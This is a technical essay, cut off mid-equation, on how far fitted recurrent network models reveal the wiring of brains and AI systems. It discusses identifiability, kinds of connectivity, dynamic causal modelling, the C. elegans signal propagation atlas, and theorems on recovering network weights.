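# What fitted models can show about the internal wiring of brains and AI systems

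## Fitted models, weights and identifiability

Brains and artificial neural networks both consist of many simple units that drive one another through connections of different strengths. A network's wiring is which units drive which, and how strongly. Neuroscientists hope to use it to explain much of what animals do, but it is hard to trace directly in a living brain. In *Connectivity Inference from Neural Recording Data*, Magrans de Abril, Yoshimoto and Doya (2017) describe verifying every pair of neurons anatomically or physiologically as extremely laborious. Recording the activity of hundreds or thousands of neurons at once is easier, so researchers often work backwards. They build a mathematical model of a network, adjust its parameters until its output matches the animal's behaviour or the recorded activity, and then look for the wiring in the fitted model.

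A model whose numbers have been adjusted in this way is called a fitted model. The numbers of most interest are its weights, which set how strongly one unit drives another. A good match to the data does not by itself show that the model's weights resemble the brain's connections, because a model with different wiring may match just as well.

### A recurrent network in symbols

The usual model is a recurrent neural network (RNN), in which units feed activity back to one another, so that the network's state now depends on its state a moment ago. Time advances in steps. At each step every unit adds up the activity arriving from the other units, each contribution multiplied by a weight, adds whatever comes in from outside, and passes the total through a fixed curve to give its new activity:

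x(t+1) = f(W x(t) + B u(t))

y(t) = C x(t)

Here x(t) lists the activities of all N units at time step t, and u(t) is the outside input, such as a picture or a tone. The weight matrix W is an N-by-N table. Its entry W_ij is the weight from unit j to unit i, which is positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. If unit 1 has activity 0.5 and W_21 is 2, then unit 1 adds 1 to the total arriving at unit 2. B holds the weights from the outside input to the units, and f is the curve, commonly one that flattens at both ends so that activity cannot grow without limit. The output y(t) is what an observer outside the network can measure, and C is the table that converts the units' activities into y(t). In a model of behaviour, y might be the position of a hand and C a weighted sum over all the units. In a model of a recording, y is the activity of the neurons that the electrodes reach, and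 C selects those neurons from x.

Published versions of this model often look different but are nearly equivalent. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) uses networks of 100 units, so W has 10,000 entries. The networks follow τ dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x) + B u(t) plus a noise term, where τ is a time constant. Without the noise, and with time advancing in steps of length τ, the activity r = tanh(x) follows r(t+1) = tanh(W r(t) + B u(t)), which is the form above with tanh as the curve.

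### Fitting to a task, to behaviour or to recorded activity

Fitting a network means choosing W, B and C to make some measure of error small. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The choice of error measure strongly affects what the weights could be evidence of.

Many modellers fit the network to a task. The error is then the distance between y(t) and the correct answer, and the fit requires no animal recordings. *Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks* describes an early success, in which analysis of a trained network revealed an unknown mechanism for selecting which sensory evidence to add up, depending on context. The mechanism was consistent with data from monkeys doing the task. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025) describes networks trained to produce the muscle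 activity of monkeys cycling at various speeds. Their internal activity traced stacked ellipses, in line with experimental findings. Such work links model and brain by analogy, since both solve the same problem and may therefore solve it in the same way. However, *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits* describes a family of networks with accurate muscle outputs but different internal dynamics.

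A network can be fitted to an animal's behaviour by training it to predict the choices the animal actually made, including its mistakes, rather than the correct ones. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted networks of one to four units to the choices of individual monkeys, rats and mice in tasks where the rewarded option changes without warning. Each network took the animal's previous action, the state it led to and the reward as inputs, and gave the probability of each next choice. These networks predicted the animals' choices better than more than 30 classical models of learning, but they needed between 500 and 3,000 trials per subject when fitted to one subject alone. A unit in these networks stands for a running quantity, such as the animal's current preference, rather than a neuron, so the weights describe the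 animal's strategy and not its brain's wiring.

Work on visual memory shows how much the target of the fit can change the mechanism inside a network. When people see several coloured items and must report the colour at one location, they sometimes report another item's colour, which is called a swap error. Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025), in *Setting up for failure*, found that networks trained to answer correctly made no swap errors, even when the researchers raised the noise or moved the items closer together than in training. They then trained networks on responses that contained swaps. The networks' internal activity resembled recordings from macaques only when swaps in the training responses were more likely between similar items, as they are in people. The training responses were synthetic, drawn from a statistical model that the researchers had tuned by hand, and the resemblance was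 qualitative. This resemblance makes the trained network a better hypothesis about the mechanism, which is what the researchers set out to produce.

In the remaining approach, the modeller fits the network to recorded activity, neuron by neuron. Each recorded neuron gets its own unit, and the error is the squared difference between the unit's activity and the neuron's, summed over all neurons and time steps. The network in *Selective perturbation of mirror and non-mirror neurons in an in silico model* has 355 units, each matched to a different neuron in one of three monkey brain regions involved in executing and observing grasps. Modellers can also combine targets. *Linear and categorical coding units in the mouse gustatory cortex* reports networks in which about 17% of the units were trained to reproduce the activity of recorded neurons, the other units were not matched to neurons, and the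 network as a whole was trained to make the right choice about a taste.

Because every fitted unit has a definite counterpart in the brain, this is the approach that invites claims about wiring. For the same reason, *JEDI* (2026) calls it direct inference about the brain's computations and calls task training indirect. The paper also objects that most fitted models assume one fixed W for each behaviour, whereas biological networks change how they operate even within a task. It proposes adding a second network that supplies different weights for different conditions. Weights that vary this way can hardly be a simple map of which neurons connect to which.

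### Reading fitted weights as interactions between brain regions

Perich and colleagues turned neuron-by-neuron fitting into a method for studying how brain regions influence one another, Current-Based Decomposition (CURBD). A researcher records neurons in several regions, builds a network with one unit per neuron, and adjusts W until each unit's activity follows that of its neuron. The next step is bookkeeping. The total arriving at a unit i is a sum over all the units that drive it, so one can split it by region. With two regions, A and B, it is

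(sum of W_ij x_j(t) over units j in A) + (sum of W_ik x_k(t) over units k in B),

apart from outside input. The second bracket is the "current" from B into unit i. Adding up such currents over the units of A gives an estimate of how strongly, and when, B drives A.

*Functional connectivity drifts during sleep as a marker of fluctuations* applies CURBD to pairs of neurons from different regions, with a fresh fit for every five seconds of sleep, and treats the results as the direction and size of the interactions that produced the observed activity. It favors CURBD over correlation and similar statistics because the fitted network has to reproduce the activity. But a weight may change from one five-second stretch to the next for several reasons. A synapse may have strengthened or weakened, which Magrans de Abril and colleagues note does happen over such times, or the two neurons may share an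 input that changed and that the model leaves out.

*Multiregion neuronal activity*, a review, describes an earlier network that was fitted to better data, a recording of most of the neurons in the larval zebrafish brain. The fitted coupling between the habenula and the raphe nucleus changed as the fish went from struggling against a stressor to enduring it passively. Other researchers had already suspected that this circuit played a part in passive coping, which gives the result some independent support. The review still says that causal tests will be crucial for validating such models.

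The reasoning in all these cases runs from "this W reproduces the activity, and in this W region B drives region A strongly" to "B drives A strongly in the animal". It needs a further premise: that no W with a weak drive from B would have reproduced the activity equally well. Suppose that neuron j in A and neuron k in B rise and fall together throughout the recording, because both follow the same stimulus. Then x_j(t) = x_k(t), and their joint contribution to unit i is

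W_ij x_j(t) + W_ik x_k(t) = (W_ij + W_ik) x_j(t).

A weight of 1 for A and 0 for B gives exactly the same activity as a weight of 0 for A and 1 for B. The two solutions place the source of the drive in different units, but the fitting procedure will return an answer either way. A fitted weight measures effective connectivity, which is the influence of one unit on another according to the model. Even a correct weight need not correspond to a synapse.

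McCormick (2026), in *Position*, states the missing premise generally. A question about a mechanism is identified when every mechanism compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions gives the same answer. Successful prediction does not guarantee this. McCormick gives the historical example of foul air, which predicted outbreaks of disease. The sanitation that the "bad air" theory recommended often improved health, even though microbes caused the disease.

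### Structural and practical identifiability

A quantity is identifiable when no other value of it could have produced the same data. For example, suppose an instrument measures only the sum a + b and reads 5. Then a and b could be 2 and 3, 1 and 4, or −10 and 15, so the sum is identifiable but the individual values are not. Likewise, the data determine only the sum of the weights W_ij and W_ik above.

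Structural identifiability is identifiability with unlimited, noiseless data of the given kind. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) defines it through the model's output f(t, θ), where θ stands for all the free numbers. Two values θ and θ* are indistinguishable if f(t, θ) = f(t, θ*) at every time t, and the model is structurally identifiable if no two different values are indistinguishable. In one of the paper's examples, the output exp(−θ₁t) + exp(−θ₂t) stays the same if you swap θ₁ and θ₂, so the data determine the two numbers but not which is which. The paper calls such a model locally but not globally identifiable. Another example, θ₁ exp(θ₂x + θ₃), fails more badly, because a larger θ₁ can always make up for a smaller θ₃, so infinitely many pairs fit perfectly.

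The words "of the given kind" matter in the definition. More readings of a + b, however many, cannot determine a, but one reading of a alone, combined with the known sum, determines both unknowns. *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) likewise says that new data can fix a structural failure in a biological model only if they change what the experimenter measures.

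A parameter is practically identifiable if the finite, noisy data at hand can determine it to a useful precision. Suppose an experimenter who can measure a + b gets a second instrument that measures a + 1.01b. With perfect readings, subtracting the first from the second gives 0.01b, from which both b and a can be calculated, so both are structurally identifiable. Now suppose each reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between the readings then has an error of about 0.14, and dividing by 0.01 gives an error of about 14 in b. If b is really 3, one pair of readings can't reliably show even whether it is positive. Averaging does help here, but reducing the error in b to 0.1 takes 20,000 readings from each instrument, whereas a single reading from the first instrument gives a + b to that precision.

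Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, recommend the profile likelihood test. It involves fixing one parameter at a series of values, refitting all the others each time, and plotting the best fit. If only a + b is available, the plot for a is perfectly flat, because b can offset any change in a. With the second instrument, the plot has a very shallow minimum. Wieland and colleagues count a parameter as practically identifiable if its confidence interval is finite, so b would qualify even with an error of 14. Preston and colleagues require acceptably low uncertainty. Theirs is the better standard for claims about wiring, because a finite interval can still leave open whether a weight is excitatory or inhibitory.

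Wieland and colleagues also think that structural identifiability is no longer a major obstacle in models of cell biology, and cite a model with 75 parameters that an algorithm repaired within minutes. It would be rash to assume the same of a network with 10,000 weights, because they say the problem remains hard when far fewer variables are measured than the model contains, which is normal in brain recordings.

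An unidentifiable model can still predict well. Preston and colleagues point out that the output of the model 1 + 1/θ hardly depends on θ once θ is large, so not knowing θ does little harm. Unidentifiability becomes a problem when someone uses the model outside the conditions under which it was fitted. For example, the solutions (2, 3) and (1, 4) give the same sum, but if an experimenter removes a, the first predicts 3 and the second predicts 4.

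### What remains to infer in an AI model

In an AI model, by contrast, the weights W are known. They are stored in a file, and anyone who has it can read them exactly, record the activity of every unit and run the same input as often as necessary. Researchers want to know which weights produce a given behaviour, and knowing all their values does not settle that. Suppose a unit becomes active whenever a + b exceeds 1, and the file gives a = 2 and b = 3. Either would be enough on its own, so it is unclear whether to credit a, b or both. A claimed circuit, a subset of components and connections said to carry out the behaviour, is an answer to this kind of question.

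Researchers also train surrogate models, which are simpler models that reproduce the outputs of an AI system or one of its parts, and study the surrogate's weights instead of the original's. Ji-An and colleagues do something similar when they use their tiny networks to study AI agents that have learned how to learn from reward. These researchers then face the same problem as neuroscientists. If differently built surrogates imitate the original equally well, the weights of any one of them are weak evidence about how the original works.

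*A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) treats structural identifiability as the first stage of inference, followed by practical checks, and warns that this first stage will not reveal a wrong model or a wrong biological assumption. Assessing a claim about wiring starts with specifying the kind of connection it concerns. The next steps are to ask whether the data could determine that connection in principle, measure how many wirings fit the data, and look for errors due to unrecorded neurons and false assumptions. Anatomical constraints and perturbations can then rule out some of the remaining wirings. Perturbations can also test claims about circuits and surrogates in AI models.

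## Which kind of connection is being claimed

When researchers write that neuron A is connected to neuron B, they may mean that A has a synapse on B, that their activities rise and fall together, that A drives B in a fitted model, or that B responds when someone stimulates A. Any of these can be true while the others are false, and each is based on a different measurement.

### Four kinds of connectivity and their measurements

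Synaptic connectivity is anatomical. It consists of which neurons physically contact which, and how strongly each contact acts. Anatomists trace the contacts in microscope images of the tissue to build a map called the connectome. The most mature connectome is that of the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (Sar, Patton and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 6,393 chemical synapses, which act in one direction, and 890 gap junctions, which pass current both ways. The map shows where the contacts are, but not which synapses excite and which inhibit. Electrophysiological evidence on this is still lacking, so modellers commonly assume that 26 neurons inhibit their targets and that the rest excite them.

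Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between the activities of two units. Researchers need only a recording of both units to measure it, and they usually calculate the correlation between the two. In human studies the recording often comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a slow, indirect measure of neural activity. Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, stress that finding functional connectivity does not commit researchers to any claim about what caused the dependence.

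Unlike correlation, some measures of functional connectivity have a direction. One signal "Granger-causes" another if its past improves predictions of the other's future beyond what the other's own past allows. Despite the name, this shows that one signal helps to predict the other, not that it causes it. *Disentangling causal webs in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging* (Bielczyk, Uithol and colleagues, 2019) explains that if blood flow responds faster in one region than in another, the faster region may appear to be the cause even when it is the effect. The paper also cites an fMRI study in which the main "causal hubs" turned out to be major arteries and veins.

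The weights of a fitted model measure effective connectivity. Friston and colleagues distinguish this from functional connectivity, which holds between measurements. Effective connectivity holds between the hidden neuronal states that produced those measurements, so estimating it requires an explicit model of how the states affect one another and produce the data. The result always has a direction, but it depends on the model.

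Signal propagation is the measured response of unit B when an experimenter stimulates unit A. It gives direct evidence, without a fitted model, that A affects B. However, the signal may have reached B by any route.

### Three neurons at steady state

Suppose that three neurons, A, B and C, each respond in proportion to their total input. If the outside input u stays constant, and the weights are small enough for the network to settle, the activities x satisfy

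x = W x + u.

This is the recurrent network described earlier, without the curve f, and with each neuron receiving its own outside input. Let the weight from A to B be 0.5 and the weight from B to C be 0.5, with no other synapses. An experimenter now stimulates A with an input of 1:

x_A = 1

x_B = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

x_C = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

C responds although A has no synapse on it, so a response to stimulation does not establish a synapse.

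Next, add an inhibitory synapse from A to C with a weight of −0.25. The same stimulus gives

x_C = 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.

The response has vanished although the synapse exists, so a missing response does not establish that a synapse is missing. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but near-cancellation is enough to hide a response in noisy data. The response can also have the opposite sign from the synapse. If the new synapse had a weight of −0.1, stimulating A would raise C's activity by 0.15, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that A's synapse on C is excitatory.

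In general, the responses are x = (I − W)⁻¹ u, where I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each response combines the effects of all the routes through the network, and inferring W from the responses is a separate problem.

In the same network, the correlation between A and C does not show whether a synapse connects them or which way influence runs. Without the inhibitory synapse, and with independent random input of equal variance to every neuron, the correlation between A and C is about 0.22, again with no synapse between them. *On nodes and modes in resting state fMRI* describes this "filling in" for brain regions, where an influence from one region to a second and from the second to a third produces correlations among all three. Reversing both synapses, so that C drives B and B drives A, leaves the correlation between A and C at 0.22. Restoring the inhibitory synapse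 from A to C in the original chain reduces their correlation to zero.

Effective connectivity depends on which neurons the model includes. If a researcher recorded only A and C and fitted a model in which A may drive C, they would find a weight of 0.25. Adding B to the recording and the model would reduce that weight to zero. The first model correctly predicts how C responds to A, but its weight does not represent a synapse.

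### Dynamic causal modelling

Dynamic causal modelling (DCM) is the most popular way to estimate effective connectivity between brain regions. In the original version for fMRI, which Bielczyk and colleagues describe, a researcher chooses a few regions and assigns each a hidden level of neural activity, z. These levels change according to

dz/dt = (W + u₁M₁ + u₂M₂ + …) z + B u.

The inputs u₁, u₂, … describe the experiment, such as whether a picture is on the screen or whether the person has been told to pay attention. W has the same role as before, with regions in place of units. M₁ contains the changes that the first input makes to W, and B again holds the input weights. (DCM papers usually call these tables A, B and C, respectively.) A second set of equations converts z into the blood signal that the scanner should detect, which typically peaks four to six seconds after the neural activity.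 The parameters of these equations can differ between regions, which addresses the problem of unequal blood responses.

The researcher specifies a range of plausible values for each parameter in advance, and fitting the model to the data updates these ranges. Usually the researcher fits several models with different connections, compares their evidence, a score that rises with accuracy and falls with complexity, and takes the connection strengths from the best model. These strengths estimate how strongly activity in one region raises or lowers activity in another, given the chosen regions and equations. Bielczyk and colleagues make clear that the signs of these estimates do not refer to excitatory or inhibitory synapses.

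DCM and correlation can give different results. *The Hierarchical Organization of the Default, Dorsal Attention and Salience Networks* reports a fairly strong correlation between the right anterior insula and the right inferior frontal gyrus, but DCM found an influence only from the insula to the gyrus. The left frontal eye field and the left inferior frontal gyrus were also correlated, but DCM found no connection from the eye field to the gyrus. One would expect these differences if DCM works, but they do not show that its results are right.

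Critics have challenged DCM on the number of possible models, the validity of the procedure for choosing among them, and the difficulty of validating the chosen model. The number of models is the most serious problem for claims about wiring. *Dynamic causal modelling of effective connectivity from fMRI* estimates that about 10 billion models were possible for its network of only four regions, although most were implausible from the start. The study compared 48, at a time when published studies typically compared fewer than 15. Such a comparison can only identify the best of the models tested, and all of them may be wrong.

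Friston, Daunizeau and Stephan (2013) replied to the critics in *Model selection and gobbledygook*, and the critics answered in *Response to commentaries on our paper* (Lohmann, Erfurth and colleagues, 2013). Other papers show how DCM users deal with the problem. *Ten simple rules for dynamic causal modeling* accepts that any inference is conditional on the chosen model and warns that meaningless models can fit perfectly. It therefore requires model comparison before anyone interprets a parameter. Rosa, Friston and Penny (2012), in *Post-hoc selection of dynamic causal models*, examine a shortcut in which the researcher fits only the largest model and uses that fit to calculate the evidence for every smaller model within it. This makes it practical to search a huge number of models, but none of them can include a region that the largest model leaves out.

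Friston and colleagues called choosing and exploring the set of models "an outstanding conceptual issue for DCM". Faster computers have not settled the issue. *Characterizing Network Search Algorithms Developed for Dynamic Causal Modeling* describes fitting all 65,536 models in each of ten cases, but still says little is known about the best way to search.

DCM's validation record is mixed. Friston and colleagues cite animal studies in which drugs or invasive chemical measurements independently supported DCM's estimates. Bielczyk and colleagues discuss a well-known simulation study in which most methods for inferring causes from fMRI performed at or near chance. That study is not a fair test of DCM because it generated its artificial data with DCM's own equations.

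### The signal propagation atlas of *C. elegans*

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured signal propagation across most of the worm's head, where they could compare it with a connectome. They used optogenetics, the technique of controlling neurons with light. They engineered the worms' neurons to contain a light-sensitive protein system, which allowed light to activate them, and a calcium indicator, which glows more brightly when a neuron is active. Coloured markers let them identify individual neurons. Every 30 seconds, a laser spot the size of a neuron activated one cell, usually chosen at random, for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds while a microscope recorded the others. The worms were immobilised but awake, and the evoked activity was about as strong as the natural response to an odour.

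Recordings from 113 worms covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head, counting each direction separately. Randi and colleagues compared each neuron's activity after stimulation with its activity in recordings without stimulation. By a strict statistical test, 1,310 pairs (6%) showed a response. A separate test identified pairs with good evidence of no response. Many pairs passed neither test, so some of the other 94% may also interact. Of the responses that passed the first test, 11% were inhibitory. This is probably an underestimate, because inhibition is visible only in a neuron that is already active.

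The responses partly followed the anatomy. Pairs with a direct synapse or gap junction were more likely to respond, and responses became rarer as the shortest anatomical route grew longer. For responding pairs, the shortest route averaged 2.1 steps, which suggests that many signals passed through intermediate neurons, as in the chain from A to C, or travelled outside the wiring.

However, a large fraction of directly wired pairs fell into the no-response group. Cancellation between routes could explain some of these cases, but some of the pairs may simply have weak or unreliable synapses. Randi and colleagues counted a pair as wired if even one of four connectomes contained a single contact between the two neurons, and their no-response test allowed differences of up to 1.2 standard deviations from the unstimulated recordings.

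Signals can travel between neurons by any route, so a count of direct synapses predicts responses poorly. Randi and colleagues therefore also simulated the whole network. They took connection strengths from the connectomes and signs from gene expression, stimulated each simulated neuron, and compared the predicted responses with the measured ones. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured responses. Over all pairs, though, R² for response size was below 0, meaning that the predictions, even after rescaling, did worse than assigning every pair the average response. Agreement improved but remained poor when the researchers fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements while allowing only connections in the connectome.

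The simulation may have failed because its assumptions about timing or about how neurons respond to input are wrong, or because the connectome lacks some of the routes that signals take. To investigate the second possibility, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms without UNC-31, a protein that helps neurons release the contents of dense-core vesicles. These vesicles carry neuropeptides and other transmitters that can diffuse through the surrounding fluid to neurons the releasing cell does not touch. A map of synapses cannot show this extrasynaptic signalling.

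Many responses persisted in the mutants, as expected of signals that travel through synapses or gap junctions. But a smaller proportion of neuron pairs responded than in worms with the protein, and the responses matched the anatomy somewhat better, though still poorly. Extrasynaptic routes missing from the anatomical map therefore seem to explain only part of the mismatch.

The neuron RID is the clearest case. Its outgoing synapses are few and weak, and the simulation predicted no response to it in the neuron types URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly when the researchers stimulated RID, but weakly or not at all in the mutants. These neurons also have receptors for neuropeptides that RID produces. The shortest anatomical routes from RID to them take two or three steps and rely on single contacts that appear in only one of the four connectomes. RID was too dim for the researchers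 to confirm its activation in the usual way, but the evidence from the mutants, the receptors and the anatomy suggests that RID signals to these neurons through neuropeptides rather than through synapses.

A search for similar cases found 53 pairs that responded in worms with UNC-31 and showed good evidence of no response in the mutants. For most of them, gene expression data showed a matching neuropeptide and receptor. Randi and colleagues call these pairs candidates for purely extrasynaptic signalling. That caution is appropriate because the mutants lacked the protein throughout their lives, and their nervous systems may have differed in other ways. Signals in these pairs were about as fast as in responding pairs generally, so a fast response is not a reliable sign of a synapse either.

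Randi and colleagues also tested which description best predicted the correlations between neurons in unstimulated worms. Synapse counts did poorly. The simulation built on the connectome did better, though still fairly poorly, and predictions from the measured responses did best. These response-based predictions improved markedly when the researchers drove the simulated activity from a chosen set of six neurons. Choosing the set that works best tends to raise the score, but the researchers also looked for the best set for the anatomical simulation, which performed best with all neurons driven.

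The atlas has limits even as a record of signal propagation. The engineered worms moved at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, and their signalling may have differed too. Responses in most pairs varied between trials and animals, sometimes in sign. Randi and colleagues also stress that the atlas measures influence through all routes and does not identify direct connections.

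### What each kind of evidence permits one to say

| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A traced contact from A to B | "A synapses on B" | "A excites B" |
| Correlated activity | "A and B were active together under these conditions" | "A influences B" |
| A's past improves predictions of B | "A's activity helps to predict B's" | "A causes B's activity" |
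| A weight in a fitted model | "In this model, A drives B" | "A drives B in the animal" |
| B responds when an experimenter stimulates A | "A influences B" | "A synapses on B" |
| B does not respond | "We detected no net influence of A on B" | "A has no synapse on B" |
| B's response disappears in *unc-31* mutants | "A's influence on B depends on UNC-31" | "A reaches B through one particular neuropeptide" |

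The terms in a paper's title or abstract are a poor guide to which row applies, and the method is a better one. Randi and colleagues call pairs of neurons "functionally connected" based on responses to stimulation, and explain that they mean effective connections. Sar and colleagues use "functional connectivity" for correlations between voltages, which they obtain by stimulating simulated neurons in a computer model of the worm.

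Combining two kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim than either kind alone, but it may not show how the two findings are related. If neuron A has a synapse on neuron B and B responds when A is active, the evidence supports saying that A synapses on B and influences it. To show that A influences B *through that synapse*, an experimenter would have to block the synapse and see the response change, or rule out other routes from A to B.

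## Whether the data could determine the weights in principle

Even perfect data can leave a network's weights undetermined. How much remains undetermined depends on whether the data describe the network's behaviour, meaning its inputs and outputs, or the activity of its internal units.

### Linear networks with identical behaviour

The recurrent network described earlier, x(t+1) = f(W x(t) + B u(t)) with output y(t) = C x(t), becomes linear without the curve f, because each unit's new activity is then its total input. In this example, the linear network starts with all activities at zero, and an observer can choose any input u and measure the output y exactly but cannot see the units.

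Now choose any N-by-N table T that has an inverse, and define new activities x′ = T x, each of which is a weighted mixture of the old ones. Multiplying the equation for x(t+1) by T gives

x′(t+1) = T W x(t) + T B u(t) = (T W T⁻¹) x′(t) + (T B) u(t).

Since x = T⁻¹ x′, the output is y(t) = (C T⁻¹) x′(t). These equations describe another network, with weight matrix T W T⁻¹, input weights T B and output weights C T⁻¹. It gives the same output as the original for every input at every time. The change from W to T W T⁻¹ is called a similarity transformation.

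Two units are enough to show what this does to a claim about wiring. In the unconnected network, each unit drives only itself:

W = [[0.9, 0], [0, 0.1]], B = (1, 1), C = (1, 1).

In the excitatory network, each unit also excites the other, and only unit 1 receives the input and contributes to the output:

W = [[0.5, 0.4], [0.4, 0.5]], B = (√2, 0), C = (√2, 0).

The table T = [[1, 1], [1, −1]]/√2 converts the unconnected network into the excitatory one. If the observer sends in a single pulse of size 1, the units behave differently but the outputs agree:

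| Steps after the pulse | Units 1 and 2, unconnected network | Units 1 and 2, excitatory network | Output of either network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.71, 0.57 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81, 0.01 | 0.58, 0.57 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.729, 0.001 | 0.52, 0.51 | 0.73 |

In both cases the output k steps after the first response is 0.9^k + 0.1^k. No other input would tell the networks apart either, because a linear network's response to any input is a sum of scaled and delayed copies of its response to a pulse.

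Changing both weights of 0.4 to −0.4 gives a third network with the same output. The units now inhibit each other, but the two minus signs cancel when activity returns to unit 1. The output therefore doesn't determine whether the units excite each other, inhibit each other or have no connection.

With one input and one output, W, B and C together contain N² + 2N weights. T contains N² numbers that anyone can choose almost freely, so behaviour can determine only the remaining 2N quantities. In the two-unit example, these are the decay factors 0.9 and 0.1 and the size of each component's contribution to the output. A network of 100 units has 10,200 weights, but its behaviour can determine only 200 quantities. Someone who has seen only the outputs in the table can tell that the network has a slowly decaying component and a quickly decaying one, but not how its units are connected.

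### Nonlinear networks and the uniqueness of weights

The curve f removes most of this freedom. T mixes the activities of different units, and mixing them before applying a curve usually gives a different result from mixing them afterwards. If both networks use f = tanh and receive a pulse of 1, one measurement is enough to tell them apart, because the unconnected network's first output is 2 tanh(1) = 1.52, while the excitatory network's is √2 tanh(√2) = 1.26.

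In *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (1993), Albertini and Sontag studied networks whose activity changes continuously in time. They proved that if two such networks use the same smooth nonlinear curve and give the same output for every possible input, then, for almost all choices of weights, they have the same number of units and the same weights, except that the units may be in a different order and some signs may be reversed. Signs can be reversed only if the curve is odd, meaning that f(−s) = −f(s), as with tanh.

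A single unit shows why the result holds. Let its input weight be b and its output weight c, so that its output is c tanh(bu). For small inputs this is close to cbu, so an observer learns only the product cb. The pairs b = 1, c = 2 and b = 2, c = 1 then give nearly the same output. For large inputs their outputs level off at 2 and 1, which reveals c and therefore b. Only reversing both signs leaves the output unchanged, because (−c) tanh(−bu) = c tanh(bu). The output of a linear unit never levels off, so an observer can learn only the product.

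Albertini and Sontag's *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks* extended the theorem to networks that advance in steps, like the one used here. For odd curves, a network of N units has at most 2^N × N! equivalents, because the units can be put in N! orders, each with 2^N choices of sign. That limit is eight for two units and about 10^188 for 100 units, but these equivalents are separate points rather than the continuous range of alternatives that a linear network has.

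The remaining ambiguity matters for claims about wiring. Reversing a unit's sign reverses all its incoming and outgoing weights, except the weight from the unit to itself. If the excitatory network uses tanh, it still behaves exactly like its inhibitory counterpart. Because the order of the units is arbitrary, behaviour cannot determine which unit corresponds to which neuron, even if it determines every weight.

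Networks in AI often use the curve max(0, s), known as a rectified linear unit or ReLU. Each such unit switches on abruptly, which helps an observer infer its weights. Suppose a unit contributes 2 max(0, x − 1) to the output. This contribution stays at zero until x reaches 1 and then rises with a slope of 2. The position of the bend gives the ratio of the unit's threshold to its input weight, and the change in slope gives the product of its input and output weights. But max(0, 2x − 2) gives the same output, so the observer cannot tell a weak input weight followed by a strong output weight from the reverse.

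*Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits* (2021) applies this idea to a network with one layer of such units. Its method finds the bends by trying different inputs, then examines a region of inputs where every unit is off. Under three conditions on the network, this recovers all the weights up to the order of the units and a positive scale factor for each. Not knowing the scale is less harmful than not knowing the sign if the question is whether a connection excites or inhibits. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) cites work by Rolnick and Kording on the harder problem of identifying an unknown ReLU network's architecture as well as its weights. *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019) describes a theorem by Fefferman about tanh networks with several layers and no feedback. Under certain conditions,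 two such networks that compute the same function differ only by rearrangements and sign changes of this kind.

### Why brain data rarely meet the conditions

These theorems compare complete input-output behaviour. In the version for recurrent networks, the observer starts the network from rest, supplies any sequence of inputs and measures the outputs without error. An experimenter can choose what an animal sees or hears, but cannot control all the input a brain region receives from the rest of the brain, or reset the brain to rest before each trial. The measured output is often just a choice between two options on each of a few thousand trials.

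Weak inputs are also a problem, because they keep a network in its nearly linear range. With a pulse of 0.1 instead of 1, the first outputs of the two tanh networks are 0.1993 and 0.1987. Perfect data would still separate the networks, but a measurement error of 1% would hide the difference in any single trial, so structural identifiability is then little help in practice.

The observer must also know the architecture (the form of the equations). Albertini and Sontag relax this condition somewhat by showing that behaviour largely determines the curve f too, but they still assume that the units follow one simple equation with fixed weights. If real neurons follow other equations, the theorem does not establish what the fitted weights mean.

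Two units that receive the same inputs with the same weights are redundant. They rise and fall together, so only the sum of their weights onto a third unit affects the output. The theorem for networks with discrete steps therefore requires that no two units have weights from the outside inputs that are identical or exact opposites. Every unit must also receive some outside input and contribute directly to some output. With a single input, the entries of B must all be nonzero and differ in absolute value.

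Neither two-unit network meets this last condition, because B is (1, 1) in the unconnected network and contains a zero in the excitatory one. Albertini and Sontag call the conditions generic, because weights drawn at random would almost certainly satisfy them. But the weights that result from evolution and development are not random, so a brain can easily be an exception. For example, many neurons receive no direct sensory input and have no direct effect on a muscle, so the corresponding entries of B and C are exactly zero.

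Even if a network fails the conditions, a different argument might show that its weights are identifiable. *Local Identifiability of Networks with Nonlinear Node Dynamics* (2024) studies networks in which an experimenter excites certain nodes and measures certain nodes. It points out that the measurement must come late enough for every weight on the paths between them to have affected the output. In the excitatory network, the two weights of 0.4 first affect the output three steps after the pulse, so a shorter experiment could not determine them, whatever f was.

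AI models come closer to meeting the conditions, because anyone with access can choose the inputs and, in many cases, obtain outputs without noise. Redundant units can still make it impossible to recover the weights from outputs alone.

### Counting equations in recorded activity

Recording the units removes much of the ambiguity. Suppose that an experimenter records both units of the linear unconnected network after a pulse. Their activities are (1, 1), then (0.9, 0.1), then (0.81, 0.01). The weights onto unit 1 must therefore satisfy

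W₁₁ + W₁₂ = 0.9

0.9 W₁₁ + 0.1 W₁₂ = 0.81,

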